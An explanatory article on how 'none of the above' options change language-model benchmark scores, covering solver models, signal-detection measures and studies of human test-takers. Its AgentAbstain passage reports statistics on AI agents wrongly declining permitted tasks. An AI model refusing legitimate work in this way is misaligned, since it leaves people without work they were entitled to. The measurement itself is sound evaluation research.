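# "None of the above" options in language model tests

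## Multiple-choice tests and the "none of the above" option

"None of the above" is a multiple-choice option that is correct only when every other option is wrong. Educators have long argued about whether to use it. More recently, researchers have begun including it in tests for large language models, usually by taking a question from an existing test and replacing the correct answer with "none of the above". Models that answered the original question correctly then often pick one of the wrong answers. They may have lacked the knowledge the question was meant to test. But the change may also have made the question flawed, or models may rarely choose "none of the above" regardless of their knowledge.

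### Parts of a question, and the guessing floor

A multiple-choice question has a stem, which is the question itself, and a list of options. The option that earns the mark is the key. The others are distractors, and a good distractor is wrong in a tempting way: Tarrant, Ware and Mohammed (2009), in *An assessment of functioning and non-functioning distractors in multiple-choice questions*, recommend basing each one on a common misconception. The format is older than computers. Frederick Kelly devised it in 1914 for a reading test in Kansas, and the US Army tried it on a large scale in 1917. Marking by hand was the bottleneck until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on automatic grading, according to Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*

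Because the correct answer is always on the list, a blind guess among n options has a 1/n chance of being right. Random guessing therefore scores about 25% on a four-option test and 20% on a five-option test. This expected score is the guessing floor. Guessing also inflates the scores of students who know some of the answers. A student who knows a share p of the answers and guesses blindly at the rest has an expected score of p + (1 − p)/n. On a four-option test, a student who knows 60% of the answers would score 70% on average.

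Few people guess blindly, though. A student who can rule out k options guesses among the remaining n − k, so ruling out two of four raises the chance of a correct guess from 25% to 50%. A student who knows 60% of the answers and can do this on the rest would expect to score 80%. Real distractors are often easy to rule out. Tarrant and colleagues found that, in 514 four-option questions from seven nursing exams in Hong Kong, 35% of the distractors were chosen by fewer than 5% of the students, and 10% were chosen by nobody. That is about one useless distractor per question, so for anyone who knew a little about the subject, the realistic minimum score to expect from guessing was closer to a third than to a quarter.

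### Why benchmarks use the format

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with recorded answers, on which researchers compare models. Multiple choice makes marking easy and exact, because a program only has to check one letter. Free-text answers are harder to mark because the same answer can be worded in different ways. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". A program that compares strings of text would count these as different answers. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, say they chose multiple choice because free text is hard to evaluate and has no standard metric.

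Multiple-choice questions are much more common in tests of language models than similar tasks are in everyday use. Balepur and colleagues count the format in 71% of the tasks in OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 79% of those on the OpenLLM leaderboard. They estimate that only about 7% of user requests in a collection of ChatGPT conversations involve judging or comparing answers.

Marking procedures usually force a choice as well. Hendrycks and colleagues count whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model cannot leave a question blank. In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) let the model write out its reasoning, then use a program to search the text for a phrase such as "answer is (C)". If two searches fail, the program picks an option at random, so a model that rejected every option without naming a letter would be given a random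 answer.

### How a correct choice comes about

*Does Using None-of-the-Above (NOTA) Hurt Students' Confidence?* (Little, 2023) includes a trivia question about what Koreans call their currency. The options are yen, won, peso, renminbi (yuan) and rupee, and the correct answer is won. People can reach that answer in different ways and get the same mark. One person would have said "won" without seeing the list. Another could not have produced the word but recognises it. A third remembers that the yen is Japanese and the rupee Indian, and guesses among the remaining options, which is called partial elimination. A fourth picks whichever option looks most Korean without considering whether it is true, which is called best-match choice.

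Language models can also answer correctly by remembering the test itself, because benchmark questions circulate on the internet and end up in training text. Balepur and colleagues cite an estimate that GPT-3 had seen 45% of the test set of RACE, a reading-comprehension benchmark. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 96% of a set of RACE questions correctly with the passage and 67% with the passage deleted, while random guessing would score about 25%. Common sense and memory may each explain part of the model's advantage over guessing without the passage, but the score alone isn't enough to tell how much each contributed.

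Much of the work on "none of the above" stems from a suspicion that models pick the best match among the listed options without judging whether it is true. Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, point out that a model can do well on ordinary multiple choice just by weighing the options against each other, and they wanted to know whether it could judge each option on its own. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) states the suspicion as a hypothesis in its title. Researchers can't tell from an ordinary question which of these a model is doing, because the correct answer is both true and the least incorrect option.

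Test makers care how a test-taker reaches an answer because they use the mark to measure a construct, the knowledge or ability they are interested in. Patients don't come with a list of possible diagnoses, and a model that can pick the right diagnosis from a list may fail to produce it unaided. Balepur and colleagues treat picking and producing as separate skills for this reason. Examiners have tried to get at the difference through scoring, for instance by subtracting marks for wrong answers or by letting students cross out the options they can reject. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* reports that more than 95% of paediatrics and gynaecology students who could cross out options showed partial knowledge on at least one question. Adding "none of the above" is a smaller change than a new scoring rule, since it alters one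 line of the question and leaves the marking alone.

### One question in five forms

Here is the currency question again, with the changes that researchers make to benchmarks. NOTA is the usual abbreviation for "none of the above".

| Form | Options | Correct response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | yen, won, peso, renminbi, rupee | won |
| NOTA-keyed | yen, peso, renminbi, rupee, none of the above | none of the above |
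| NOTA-distractor | yen, won, peso, renminbi, none of the above | won |
| Missing-answer | yen, peso, renminbi, rupee (the instructions permit declining) | decline |
| Added "I don't know" | yen, won, peso, renminbi, rupee, I don't know | won, or "I don't know" from someone who doesn't |

In the NOTA-keyed form, the answerer has to reject every substantive option, either by checking them one at a time or by recalling "won" and noticing that it isn't there. Blind guessing still scores 20%. In the missing-answer form, a blind pick from the list scores zero because every listed option is wrong. However, an answerer who always chose NOTA in the first form, or always declined in the second, would get full marks. The NOTA-distractor form is a useful control because the same habit scores zero there.

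Studies mix NOTA-keyed and NOTA-distractor questions in different proportions, so their averages are hard to compare. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests the two types separately. *WiCkeD* (Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe, 2025) replaces an option chosen at random, so only about a quarter of the altered four-option questions are NOTA-keyed and the rest keep their original answer. With ten options, the share falls to a tenth. Kadavath and colleagues always replace the last option, whether or not it is correct. An average over such a mixture will show a smaller effect than a result on NOTA-keyed questions alone, even if the models behave identically.

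Test designers can also add NOTA as an extra option instead of replacing an existing one. *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, keeps all four original options in one of its conditions and adds NOTA as a fifth. Random guessing then scores 20% on average, rather than the 25% it scores when NOTA replaces an option.

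Tests also differ in how they let a model decline to answer. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* includes a test that removes the correct answer and whose instructions allow the model to answer "none". *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) lets the model reply ABSTAIN, which scores zero, and deducts marks for choosing any remaining option.

### "None of the above" is not "I don't know"

"None of the above" means that no listed answer is correct, which is true or false regardless of who chooses it. "I don't know" is a claim about the test-taker's own knowledge, so it can be true for one test-taker and false for another.

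A person may have reason to answer "none of the above" but not "I don't know", or the reverse. In the currency question, where "none of the above" is correct, someone who knows which countries use the yen, the peso, the renminbi and the rupee can choose it correctly without knowing what Korea's currency is called. That person could also truthfully answer "I don't know" if asked the question without the options. Someone who remembers "won" can reject the list but cannot truthfully say "I don't know". Someone who knows nothing about currencies has good reason to say "I don't know", but would only be guessing if they chose "none of the above".

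Kadavath and colleagues make much the same distinction for language models. They ask a model how likely a proposed answer is to be true, and separately train models to predict whether they will answer a question correctly. A bare ABSTAIN blurs this distinction, because a model may choose it after rejecting the options or because it never knew the answer. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* therefore also reports results for only the questions that the model solved consistently before the deletion. *What the Abstention Option Measures* (2026) instead uses "Cannot be determined", which implies that nobody could answer from the information given.

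Failing to choose NOTA does not prove ignorance either. Little describes earlier experiments in which people avoided NOTA on questions they could have answered without seeing any options.

### The benchmarks and the ways of prompting

Four benchmarks account for much of the evidence.

- MMLU, by Hendrycks and colleagues, has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected them from free online sources, including practice exams. Tam and colleagues found that 352 of its questions, about 2.5%, already contained a NOTA option.
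- MMLU-Pro, by Wang and colleagues, is a harder successor with 12,032 questions in 14 fields. It has up to ten options per question and 9.47 on average, which pushes the guessing floor down to a little over 10%.
- MedQA comes from medical licensing exams. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, gathered 12,723 questions in English, with four options each, and the task is to choose the "most appropriate" one (a wording that causes trouble once somebody deletes the best of several defensible answers). It is still in use, for example in the medical test suite *Medmarks* (2026).
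- QuALITY tests reading. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021), in *QuALITY*, paid writers to compose four-option questions on passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. It has 6,737 questions, and people who read the whole passage get 93.5% of them right.

A model's score depends on how it goes about answering as well as on the questions. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei and colleagues, 2022) did this by showing the model a few worked examples. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. Asked for the answer straight away, the model gave 27. After seeing examples with the steps written out, it subtracted 20, added 6 and arrived at 9. Wang and colleagues report that the technique raised the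 score of OpenAI's GPT-4o by 19% on MMLU-Pro, but slightly lowered models' scores or made no difference on the original MMLU, where most questions call for a fact more than a calculation.

A reasoning model does this without prompting because its developers have trained it to. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, started from an ordinary language model and rewarded it for correct final answers in the required format, but not for any particular way of reaching them. During training, its responses grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternative approaches. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) lists OpenAI's o1, Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.5 as models of the same type. The distinction matters for NOTA questions because a model that has to reply with a single letter cannot go through the options in writing.

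Models usually score much lower when "none of the above" replaces the correct answer. In tests of 28 models by Tam and colleagues, scores fell by 30–50%. The drop might show that models had memorised answers or were choosing the best match, or only that they are unwilling to reject a whole list. The altered question may also measure a different construct from the original, in which case a model could lose marks without knowing any less about the subject than its original score suggested.

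## What each way of answering predicts when the correct option is replaced

When "none of the above" replaces the correct option, one solver may lose no marks while another with the same knowledge loses all of them, because the result also depends on how a solver chooses an answer from the list.

### Three ways of answering

A solver may work out the answer first, look for it on the list, and pick NOTA if it isn't there. The other options hardly matter to this solver. It has to guess only when it can't work out an answer.

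In partial elimination, a test-taker rules out the options they recognise as wrong. Bechger, Maris and colleagues (2003) model this formally in *The Nedelsky Model For Multiple Choice Items*. A test-taker recognises a distractor as wrong with probability exp(θ − ζ)/(1 + exp(θ − ζ)), where θ is the test-taker's ability and ζ is how difficult that distractor is to rule out. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%. The model also assumes that test-takers never reject the correct option.

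A best-match chooser judges how plausible each option is and picks the most plausible. *A Signal Detection Model for Multiple-Choice Exams* uses this decision rule, though it also assumes that each examinee either knows or doesn't know each question. A pure best-match chooser compares only the substantive options, so it never picks NOTA.

### A worked example

The solver from the earlier example knows the answers to 60 of 100 four-option questions and rules out two distractors on each of the other 40, so it scores 80.

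When NOTA replaces every key, the solver doesn't find its answer among the options on the 60 questions it can solve, so it picks NOTA. On the other 40, it rules out the same two distractors and is left with one distractor and NOTA. If it is as likely to guess NOTA as the distractor, it again has a 50% chance of being right, and its score is still 80. The same holds however many distractors it can rule out, because NOTA takes the key's place among the remaining options.

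Replacing a random distractor is worse for this solver. Two times out of three, NOTA replaces a distractor the solver could have ruled out, which leaves the key, one distractor and NOTA, and a 1/3 chance of answering correctly. One time out of three, it replaces the distractor the solver couldn't rule out, which leaves the key and NOTA, and a 1/2 chance. The chance on each of the 40 questions is therefore 2/3 × 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 7/18, or about 39%, which brings the total to about 75.6.

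The table adds three other solvers. The solver that works out its answers can do so for the same 60 questions and guesses at random on the rest. The best-match chooser also gets 80 right before the correct option is replaced, and on each of the 20 questions it gets wrong, it ranks exactly one distractor above the key.

| Way of answering | Original | NOTA-keyed | NOTA-distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
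| Works out the answer and looks for it | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Partial elimination, with NOTA as a live option | 80 | 80 | 75.6 |
| Partial elimination, but never guesses NOTA | 80 | 60 | 86.7 |
| Best-match choice, never NOTA | 80 | 0 | 86.7 |

Only one solver in the table has a drop on NOTA-keyed questions that equals the credit it had been getting for partial elimination. This solver picks NOTA when it can tell the answer is missing but never as a guess, and it loses exactly the 20 marks it had gained by guessing. The solver in the row above gets the same 20 marks by the same method and loses none of them. The best-match chooser loses 80 marks, but that drop doesn't show how many of those answers it could have produced without a list.

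Having to reject every substantive option lowers the score of a solver that could have recognised the right one. Suppose that, for 20 of the 60 known answers, the solver would recognise the answer but couldn't produce it. When the correct option is replaced, the solver can only rule out two distractors and guess on those 20 questions, so its score drops from 80 to 70. The drop comes from losing the chance to recognise the answer, since this solver has no aversion to NOTA and loses no credit for elimination.

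The change can also help a solver that makes mistakes. Suppose it works out a wrong answer to each of the other 40 questions, and half of those wrong answers aren't among the options. In the original test, it would guess on those 20 questions and get about 5 right, for a total of about 65. In the NOTA-keyed version, it picks NOTA on all 20 because its answer isn't listed. NOTA is correct, even though the solver's own answers were wrong, so its score rises to 80. On NOTA-distractor questions, it picks NOTA on the same 20 and gets them all wrong, so it scores 60.

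*Multiple-choice test items with "none of the above" as an alternative*, a mathematical analysis of idealised tests, concludes that both altered forms are harder than the regular question, but that guessing offsets some of the extra difficulty when NOTA is correct.

### A threshold for rejecting the list

Real solvers probably fall somewhere between treating NOTA as just another guess and ignoring it entirely. In a simple model of these cases, the solver chooses the most plausible option if its plausibility is at least some threshold t, and chooses NOTA otherwise. This is the same as best-match choice when t is very low, and the solver always chooses NOTA when t is very high.

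Psychologists use the same rule to model eyewitnesses, who may pick someone from a police lineup or reject the whole lineup. *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification* (Yang, Burke and Healy, 2025) describes a model in which each face produces a memory signal of varying strength. The witness identifies the person whose face produces the strongest signal if that signal exceeds a criterion. The signals follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of one, and the mean is higher for a guilty suspect than for an innocent person.

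The model also applies to test questions. Suppose each distractor's plausibility has a mean of 0, the key's has a mean of 2, and the options vary independently. Without a NOTA option, this solver gets about 82% of four-option questions right. On a NOTA-keyed question, it picks NOTA if all three distractors fall below t, which has probability Φ(t)³, where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. On a NOTA-distractor question, it wrongly picks NOTA if the key and both remaining distractors fall below t, which has probability Φ(t − 2) × Φ(t)².

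| Threshold t | Picks NOTA when it is correct | Picks NOTA when it is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.5% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 60% | 11% |
| 2 | 93% | 48% |

The solver has the same knowledge in every row, but its score on questions where "none of the above" is correct ranges from far below chance to above its score on the original questions.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) tested models on lists where NOTA was the only correct option. When the other options were chosen at random from the same dataset, models picked NOTA in 93–100% of lists. With the questions' own distractors, the rate was 79–88% on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and only 7–37% on ECtHR, a legal one. A threshold for accepting an option predicts this pattern, because tempting distractors clear it more often. A flat refusal to choose NOTA can't explain it, since the same models chose NOTA readily when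 the alternatives were poor. The threshold needn't be sharp. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) models the probability of abstaining as a smooth function of confidence and question difficulty, and estimates an implicit threshold from it.

Models that answer questions about videos look more like best-match choosers. In *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026), six models were nearly as confident in their choice after the correct option was removed as they were before, and they usually gave NOTA a probability close to zero. This fits models that only compare the options with each other, but it doesn't rule out a threshold. A low threshold would produce the same choices, and because the probabilities have to be shared among the options, the best option's probability can stay high even when it is a poor answer.

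Researchers who study police lineups have had much the same argument. *Relative judgment theory and the mediation of facial recognition* (McAdoo and Gronlund, 2016) describes an experiment by Lindsay and Wells in which some witnesses saw all the faces together and others saw them one at a time. When the culprit was in the lineup, 58% of witnesses who saw the faces together identified him, compared with 50% of those who saw them singly. When he was absent, 43% of witnesses who saw the faces together identified an innocent suspect, compared with 17% of those who saw them singly. Lindsay and Wells concluded that seeing the faces together encourages people to pick whoever looks most like the culprit. Wixted and Mickes later suggested instead that people demand a stronger match when they see the faces singly. Either explanation is consistent with people choosing the nearest remaining face when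 the right one is missing, and the same is true of options on test questions.

### Separating discrimination from reluctance

Signal detection theory provides a way to separate what a solver can tell apart from how willing it is to give a particular response. Here it needs two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of NOTA-keyed questions on which the solver picks NOTA. The false-alarm rate F is the share of NOTA-distractor questions on which it picks NOTA. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, gives the standard formulas:

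d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The measure d′ ("d-prime") is how well the solver distinguishes lists that lack the answer from lists that contain it. The criterion, c, is positive when the solver is biased against choosing NOTA and negative when it is biased toward choosing it.

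For the three rows of the threshold table, the formulas give d′ values of 1.4, 1.5 and 1.6, and criteria (c) of 1.8, 0.5 and −0.7. Nearly all of the difference is in c, as expected. The value of d′ changes slightly because the solver judges the best of several options, whereas the formulas assume a single signal with the same spread in both conditions.

Wixted's example is about memory for faces. One person correctly calls 84% of the old faces old and wrongly calls 16% of the new ones old. Another has rates of 98% and 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, but the first has a higher average accuracy (84% against 74%) because the second is readier to call a face old. With NOTA, the opposite bias, a reluctance to choose it, is more likely. A model with a hit rate of 50% and a false-alarm rate of 2% also has a d′ of about 2, but on NOTA-keyed questions alone it would score 34 points below a model with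 rates of 84% and 16%.

There is some evidence that the theory fits language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) asked models to judge whether texts were AI-written and told them that either 20% or 80% of the texts were. If the theory fits, this should change the criterion but not d′. The criterion changed reliably in all 14 comparisons in which the models didn't give nearly the same answer to every text, while d′ changed reliably in only three of them. The criterion therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

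The wording of the option may matter too. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) tested GPT-3.5, an old model, on five-option arithmetic questions where the last option was always correct. The model's accuracy was 17% when that option read "Something else" and 32% when it read "None of the above". The change in wording is unlikely to have improved the model's arithmetic. But with eleven options, the wording made almost no difference.

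The formulas can't be applied to a solver that never picks NOTA, because z(0) is undefined. Wixted describes a standard repair, which replaces a rate of zero with 0.5/N, where N is the number of questions. If a best-match chooser gets 100 questions of each type, both of its rates become 0.005, so its d′ is zero and its criterion is about 2.6. The d′ is zero because the model gave the same response to both types of question, which doesn't show that it couldn't have told them apart. Wixted prefers to deal with extreme rates by improving the procedure.

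A false-alarm rate also excludes some errors. In the currency question, a solver that picks "yen" when "won" is on the list is wrong, but this doesn't count as a false alarm because the solver didn't choose NOTA. Researchers therefore need ordinary accuracy on the NOTA-distractor questions alongside d′ and c.

### Why a test needs both kinds of question

A person who says they have seen every face before gets full marks on a test that contains only faces they were shown earlier, even if they remember none of them. Wixted describes testing only one kind of item as a surprisingly common mistake. Testing a model only on questions whose correct answer is "none of the above" is the same mistake, because it gives a hit rate but no false-alarm rate.

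Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025), in *None of the Others*, replaced every key with NOTA, hoping to stop models from succeeding by memory alone. A program that always chose NOTA would score 100% on their altered test. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, instead replaced the key with NOTA in one question out of k, where k is the number of options, and replaced a random distractor with NOTA in the rest. The same program would score 1/k on this test, the same as random guessing. In general, its score equals the share of questions where NOTA is correct.

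Mixing the two types removes the reward for that habit, but a single average doesn't show how a model did on each type. With four options and one NOTA-keyed question in four, the partial eliminator that treats NOTA as a possible answer would average 76.7. The best-match chooser would average 65, which is 15 points below its score on the original test. That average doesn't show that it got every NOTA-keyed question wrong and did better than before on the others. Raman and colleagues also report the two types separately. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 had a hit rate of 58% and a false-alarm rate of 6%, which gives a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7.

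Newer models can look worse on one type of question while getting better at the task. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the same formulas to AI agents, which should carry out some tasks and decline others. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a d′ of 1.78, up from 1.37 for GPT-5.4, but its criterion also moved towards acting, from 0.13 to 0.47. These figures imply that GPT-5.5 declined about 66% of the tasks it should have declined, compared with about 71% for GPT-5.4, and wrongly declined about 9% of the rest, down from 21%. A test made up only of tasks to decline would have ranked GPT-5.4 higher, despite its lower d′.

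Some studies report errors under other names. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* reports a false-answer rate, the share of questions without a correct option that a model answers anyway, which is one minus the hit rate. It also reports a false-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions that the model declines, which corresponds to the false-alarm rate.

### Three measures of a drop

Studies also differ in how they express the fall from the original score to the altered one. The drop in points is the difference between the two accuracies. The relative drop divides that difference by the original accuracy. The chance-corrected score, which Sánchez Salido and colleagues report as Cohen's kappa, rescales each accuracy so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

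(accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

OpenAI's o3-mini scored 89% on the English MMLU questions and 65% after Sánchez Salido and colleagues had replaced the correct option in every question. The drop was 24 percentage points, or 27% of the original score. Corrected for guessing among four options, the score fell from 0.85 to 0.53. The choice of measure matters most when comparing models that start from different levels, such as o3-mini and Meta's much weaker Llama-2-7B-Chat.

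| Measure | o3-mini | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy, original to NOTA-keyed | 89% to 65% | 40% to 29% |
| Drop in points | 24 | 11 |
| Relative drop | 27% | 27.5% |
| Chance-corrected score | 0.85 to 0.53 | 0.20 to 0.05 |

Llama-2 lost 11 points and o3-mini lost 24, which is about the same share of each model's original score. But Llama-2 started only 15 points above the score expected from random guessing, while o3-mini started 64 points above it, so Llama-2 lost a much larger share of its margin over guessing. The relative drop understates a weak model's loss because the original score includes points that random guessing would have earned anyway.

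Sánchez Salido and colleagues decline to calculate the percentage fall in the chance-corrected score, because zero on that scale means the model did no better than guessing, not that it got every answer wrong. For example, GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy fell from 66% to 9% in their tests, which takes its chance-corrected score from 0.55 to −0.21, a fall of 139%.

A negative score means that a model did worse than blind guessing. Ignorance alone should leave a solver near 25%, so a model that scores 9% must be systematically avoiding NOTA, the correct option on all of these questions. The correction can't measure that avoidance, because it assumes that a solver without the answer picks blindly among all the options. Partial elimination also violates this assumption, but it makes the corrected score too high. The solver in the worked example knows only 60 of the 100 answers but scores 80%, which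 the formula turns into 0.73.

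## Evidence from examinations taken by people

People also lose marks when "none of the above" replaces the correct option, so a drop in a model's score is not enough to show that the model answers questions differently from a person. Educational researchers have studied such options since at least 1946, when Wesman and Bennett published a study of "none of these" in test construction. Their studies also help explain when people choose "none of the above" and whether they know the answer when they do.

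### How much harder the questions become

Jang, Pashler and Huber (2014), in *Manipulations of Choice Familiarity in Multiple-Choice Testing Support a Retrieval Practice Account*, taught undergraduates the English meanings of 96 Swahili words. The students then took a four-option test on most of the words. Some questions listed the correct translation without NOTA, some had NOTA as the correct answer, and some listed both the correct translation and NOTA. The researchers rotated the words through the conditions so that no type of question had harder words than another.

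They repeated the experiment with different distractors. Some were English words that the students had not seen in the lesson. Others were translations of different Swahili words from the lesson, so they looked familiar.

| Distractors on NOTA-keyed questions | Original | NOTA-keyed | NOTA-distractor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three new words | 88% | 85% | 80% |
| One familiar word and two new ones | 89% | 75% | 81% |
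| The same, in a second experiment | 91% | 74% | 85% |
| Three familiar words | 77% | 65% | 72% |

In the first three rows, the distractors on the other two types of question were always new words. In the last row, they were familiar words too.

When all the distractors were new, replacing the key lowered the students' scores by only 3 points, which was not statistically significant. With one familiar distractor, it lowered them by 14 points. Students got 25% of those questions wrong and picked the familiar word on 20% of them. Someone who always chose the most familiar option would have scored zero, so most of the students were doing something more than best-match choice. A threshold for accepting an option fits the results better, as it did for the language models in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*.

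In four experiments with 173 people, Little tested whether NOTA lowers scores when it is never the correct answer, and found no significant difference. Scores on trivia questions were 53% with NOTA and 56% without it in one experiment, and 64% and 68% in another. In two experiments with psychology classes, scores were the same with and without NOTA (68% in one and 66% in the other). These results don't rule out a small loss. For the two trivia experiments combined, the 95% confidence interval ran from an 8-point loss to a 1-point gain, which includes the 4.4 points that the partial eliminator lost in the worked example.

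A German experiment found a far larger effect. In *Welche Rolle spielen Distraktoren in Multiple-Choice-Aufgaben für die Testqualität?* (Klapproth, 2025), 128 students each took one of three versions of a 30-question test of political knowledge. Students averaged 75% on the version without NOTA. The other two versions had NOTA on every question. Students averaged 44% when NOTA was the key on 10 questions and a distractor on 20, and 49% when it was the key on 20 and a distractor on 10. The difference between the two NOTA versions was not significant. Because both versions mixed the two types of question, neither average shows how students scored on NOTA-keyed questions alone.

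Klapproth's students do not seem to have avoided NOTA. In the version where it was mostly a distractor, they chose it for about a third of all their answers and more than half of their wrong ones. Partial elimination alone would not produce a loss of that size. The result may differ from Little's because NOTA appeared more often. Little's participants saw it on about half of the questions, and it was correct on a fifth or a sixth of those. Klapproth's students saw it on every question, which may have made them more willing to doubt the other options.

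Ordinary exams suggest a smaller effect. In 1991, Robert Frary, a testing specialist at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, compared questions with and without NOTA across 20 college-level tests. According to Little, the questions with NOTA were only slightly harder on average. This comparison is less controlled than the experiments because the two groups contained different questions. Pachai, DiBattista and Kim (2015), in *A Systematic Assessment of 'None of the Above' on Multiple Choice Tests*, report that earlier studies commonly found questions harder when NOTA was the correct answer.

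### Confident wrong answers

Little's experiments also included a few questions whose correct answer was "none of the above", so that people couldn't safely ignore the option. People answered 48% and 59% of these correctly in the two trivia experiments, but only 22% and 7% in the two classes. Each class had just one such question, which had unusually tempting distractors and four options, so blind guessing would have scored 25%.

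These scores show that a group of people can score below chance on a question whose correct answer is "none of the above". They don't measure a drop in accuracy, because nobody answered the same questions with the correct answer listed among the options. GPT-3.5-Turbo's 9% over a whole benchmark is much stronger evidence of a systematic tendency than the score on one classroom question.

The students mostly did not realize they were getting the question wrong. They rated their confidence in each answer from 10 (a guess) to 50 (certain). The class that scored 22% gave that question an average rating of 37.8. The same students gave an average of 34.9 to the questions on which NOTA was a distractor, and they got 68% of those right. The video models in *When No Answer Is Correct* were similarly confident after the correct option was removed.

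After the test, Little asked people to estimate their average confidence on questions with and without NOTA. Their estimates were about 5 to 10 points lower for questions with it, although their ratings of individual answers showed no such difference. Many said that NOTA made them doubt themselves or suspect a trick. Little's explanation is that people based their overall estimates on general beliefs about NOTA, and their individual ratings on what they knew about each question.

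### Telling strong students from weak ones

A harder question can still be a good one. Examiners also consider its discrimination, which is how much more likely strong students are to answer it correctly than weak students. A common measure is the correlation between students' results on one question and their scores on the rest of the test. If NOTA mainly added luck or confusion, it should lower both this correlation and the test's reliability, which is the consistency of its measurements.

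The evidence on discrimination is mixed. Klapproth cites two studies that found no difference. Wesman and Bennett found that NOTA lowered discrimination, while Rich and Johanson found in 1990 that NOTA raised it. Pachai and colleagues say that discrimination usually doesn't change, whether NOTA is the key or a distractor. Frary's study of 20 tests also found about equal discrimination.

In Klapproth's own experiment, the average correlation was 0.45 without NOTA and 0.40 and 0.38 in the two versions with it. Reliability, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.90 without NOTA and 0.88 and 0.87 with it. None of these differences was significant, but Klapproth had fewer students than planned and acknowledges that the sample was probably too small to detect such differences.

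Even a large study that found equal correlations wouldn't settle whether NOTA questions measure the same knowledge as other questions. If NOTA is the correct answer to most questions on a test, students who choose it more readily will do better on each of those questions and on the rest of the test, so the questions will correlate partly because of that readiness. A better check would compare students' results on NOTA-keyed questions with their scores on a separate test that doesn't use the option. Researchers can make the same comparison across a set of models.

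### A correct choice based on a false belief

The main objection to NOTA is that students can choose it correctly because their own wrong answer isn't on the list, as in the earlier example of a solver that makes mistakes. A student who believes that Korea's currency is the baht, which is Thailand's, would get the mark for choosing NOTA if the list included neither "baht" nor "won".

L. J. Gross made a related objection in 1994. According to Klapproth, Gross argued that test-takers who don't know the answer tend to choose NOTA, so when NOTA is correct they get a mark without knowing the answer. One of Little's participants described doing this, explaining that teachers sometimes include NOTA only when it is correct.

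The Swahili experiments give some idea of how often people can reject all the listed answers without knowing the right one. After the multiple-choice test, Jang and colleagues showed the students each Swahili word again and asked for its meaning without giving options. In the first experiment, students chose NOTA on 85% of the NOTA-keyed questions but could translate only 34% of those words. So on at least 51% of the questions, they correctly chose NOTA but couldn't later give the word's meaning. Some of those choices may have been lucky guesses, and students may have forgotten a few words between the tests. The distractors were also easy to reject because they hadn't appeared in the lesson. When every distractor was a familiar word, the figures were 65% and 38%, so students still chose NOTA without later giving the meaning on at least 27% of the questions.

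These results count against Klapproth's suggestion that people who correctly choose NOTA have really understood the answer. They also complicate an explanation that Klapproth attributes to DiBattista and colleagues (2014), which is that NOTA-keyed questions are harder because students have to recall the answer instead of recognising it. Recalling the answer would help, but Jang's students often chose NOTA correctly without recalling it.

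Ordinary multiple choice has a similar weakness. In the first experiment, students scored 88% on questions that listed the correct translation and had no NOTA option, but they could later translate only 51% of the words. They had recognised or guessed many answers that they couldn't produce. They had at least picked the correct answer, though, whereas a student who chooses NOTA doesn't select a specific answer, so the examiner can't tell whether the student had "won" or "baht" in mind.

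An examiner could check whether students who choose NOTA know the correct answer by asking them for it. In a 2020 study by Blendermann, Little and Gray, half of the participants had to try to recall the answer whenever they chose NOTA. This would reveal students who chose NOTA with a wrong answer in mind, though it is less convenient than marking a single letter.

### The case for using it

Test-writing guides disagree about NOTA. According to Pachai's *Evaluating the use of 'none of the above' in multiple choice testing*, Haladyna and Downing examined 46 textbook passages on multiple-choice questions in 1989 and compiled 43 recommendations, including one to avoid NOTA. Their 2002 revision, written with Rodriguez, instead advised using it carefully. According to Little, most assessment researchers think it should be avoided.

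Frary (1995), in *More Multiple-choice Item Writing Do's And Don'ts*, recommends "none of the above", especially for questions that require a calculation. He argues that with this option, an uncertain student can no longer assume that one of the listed answers is right. He also writes that it makes questions better at distinguishing stronger students from weaker ones, which is a stronger claim than his own study of 20 tests supports.

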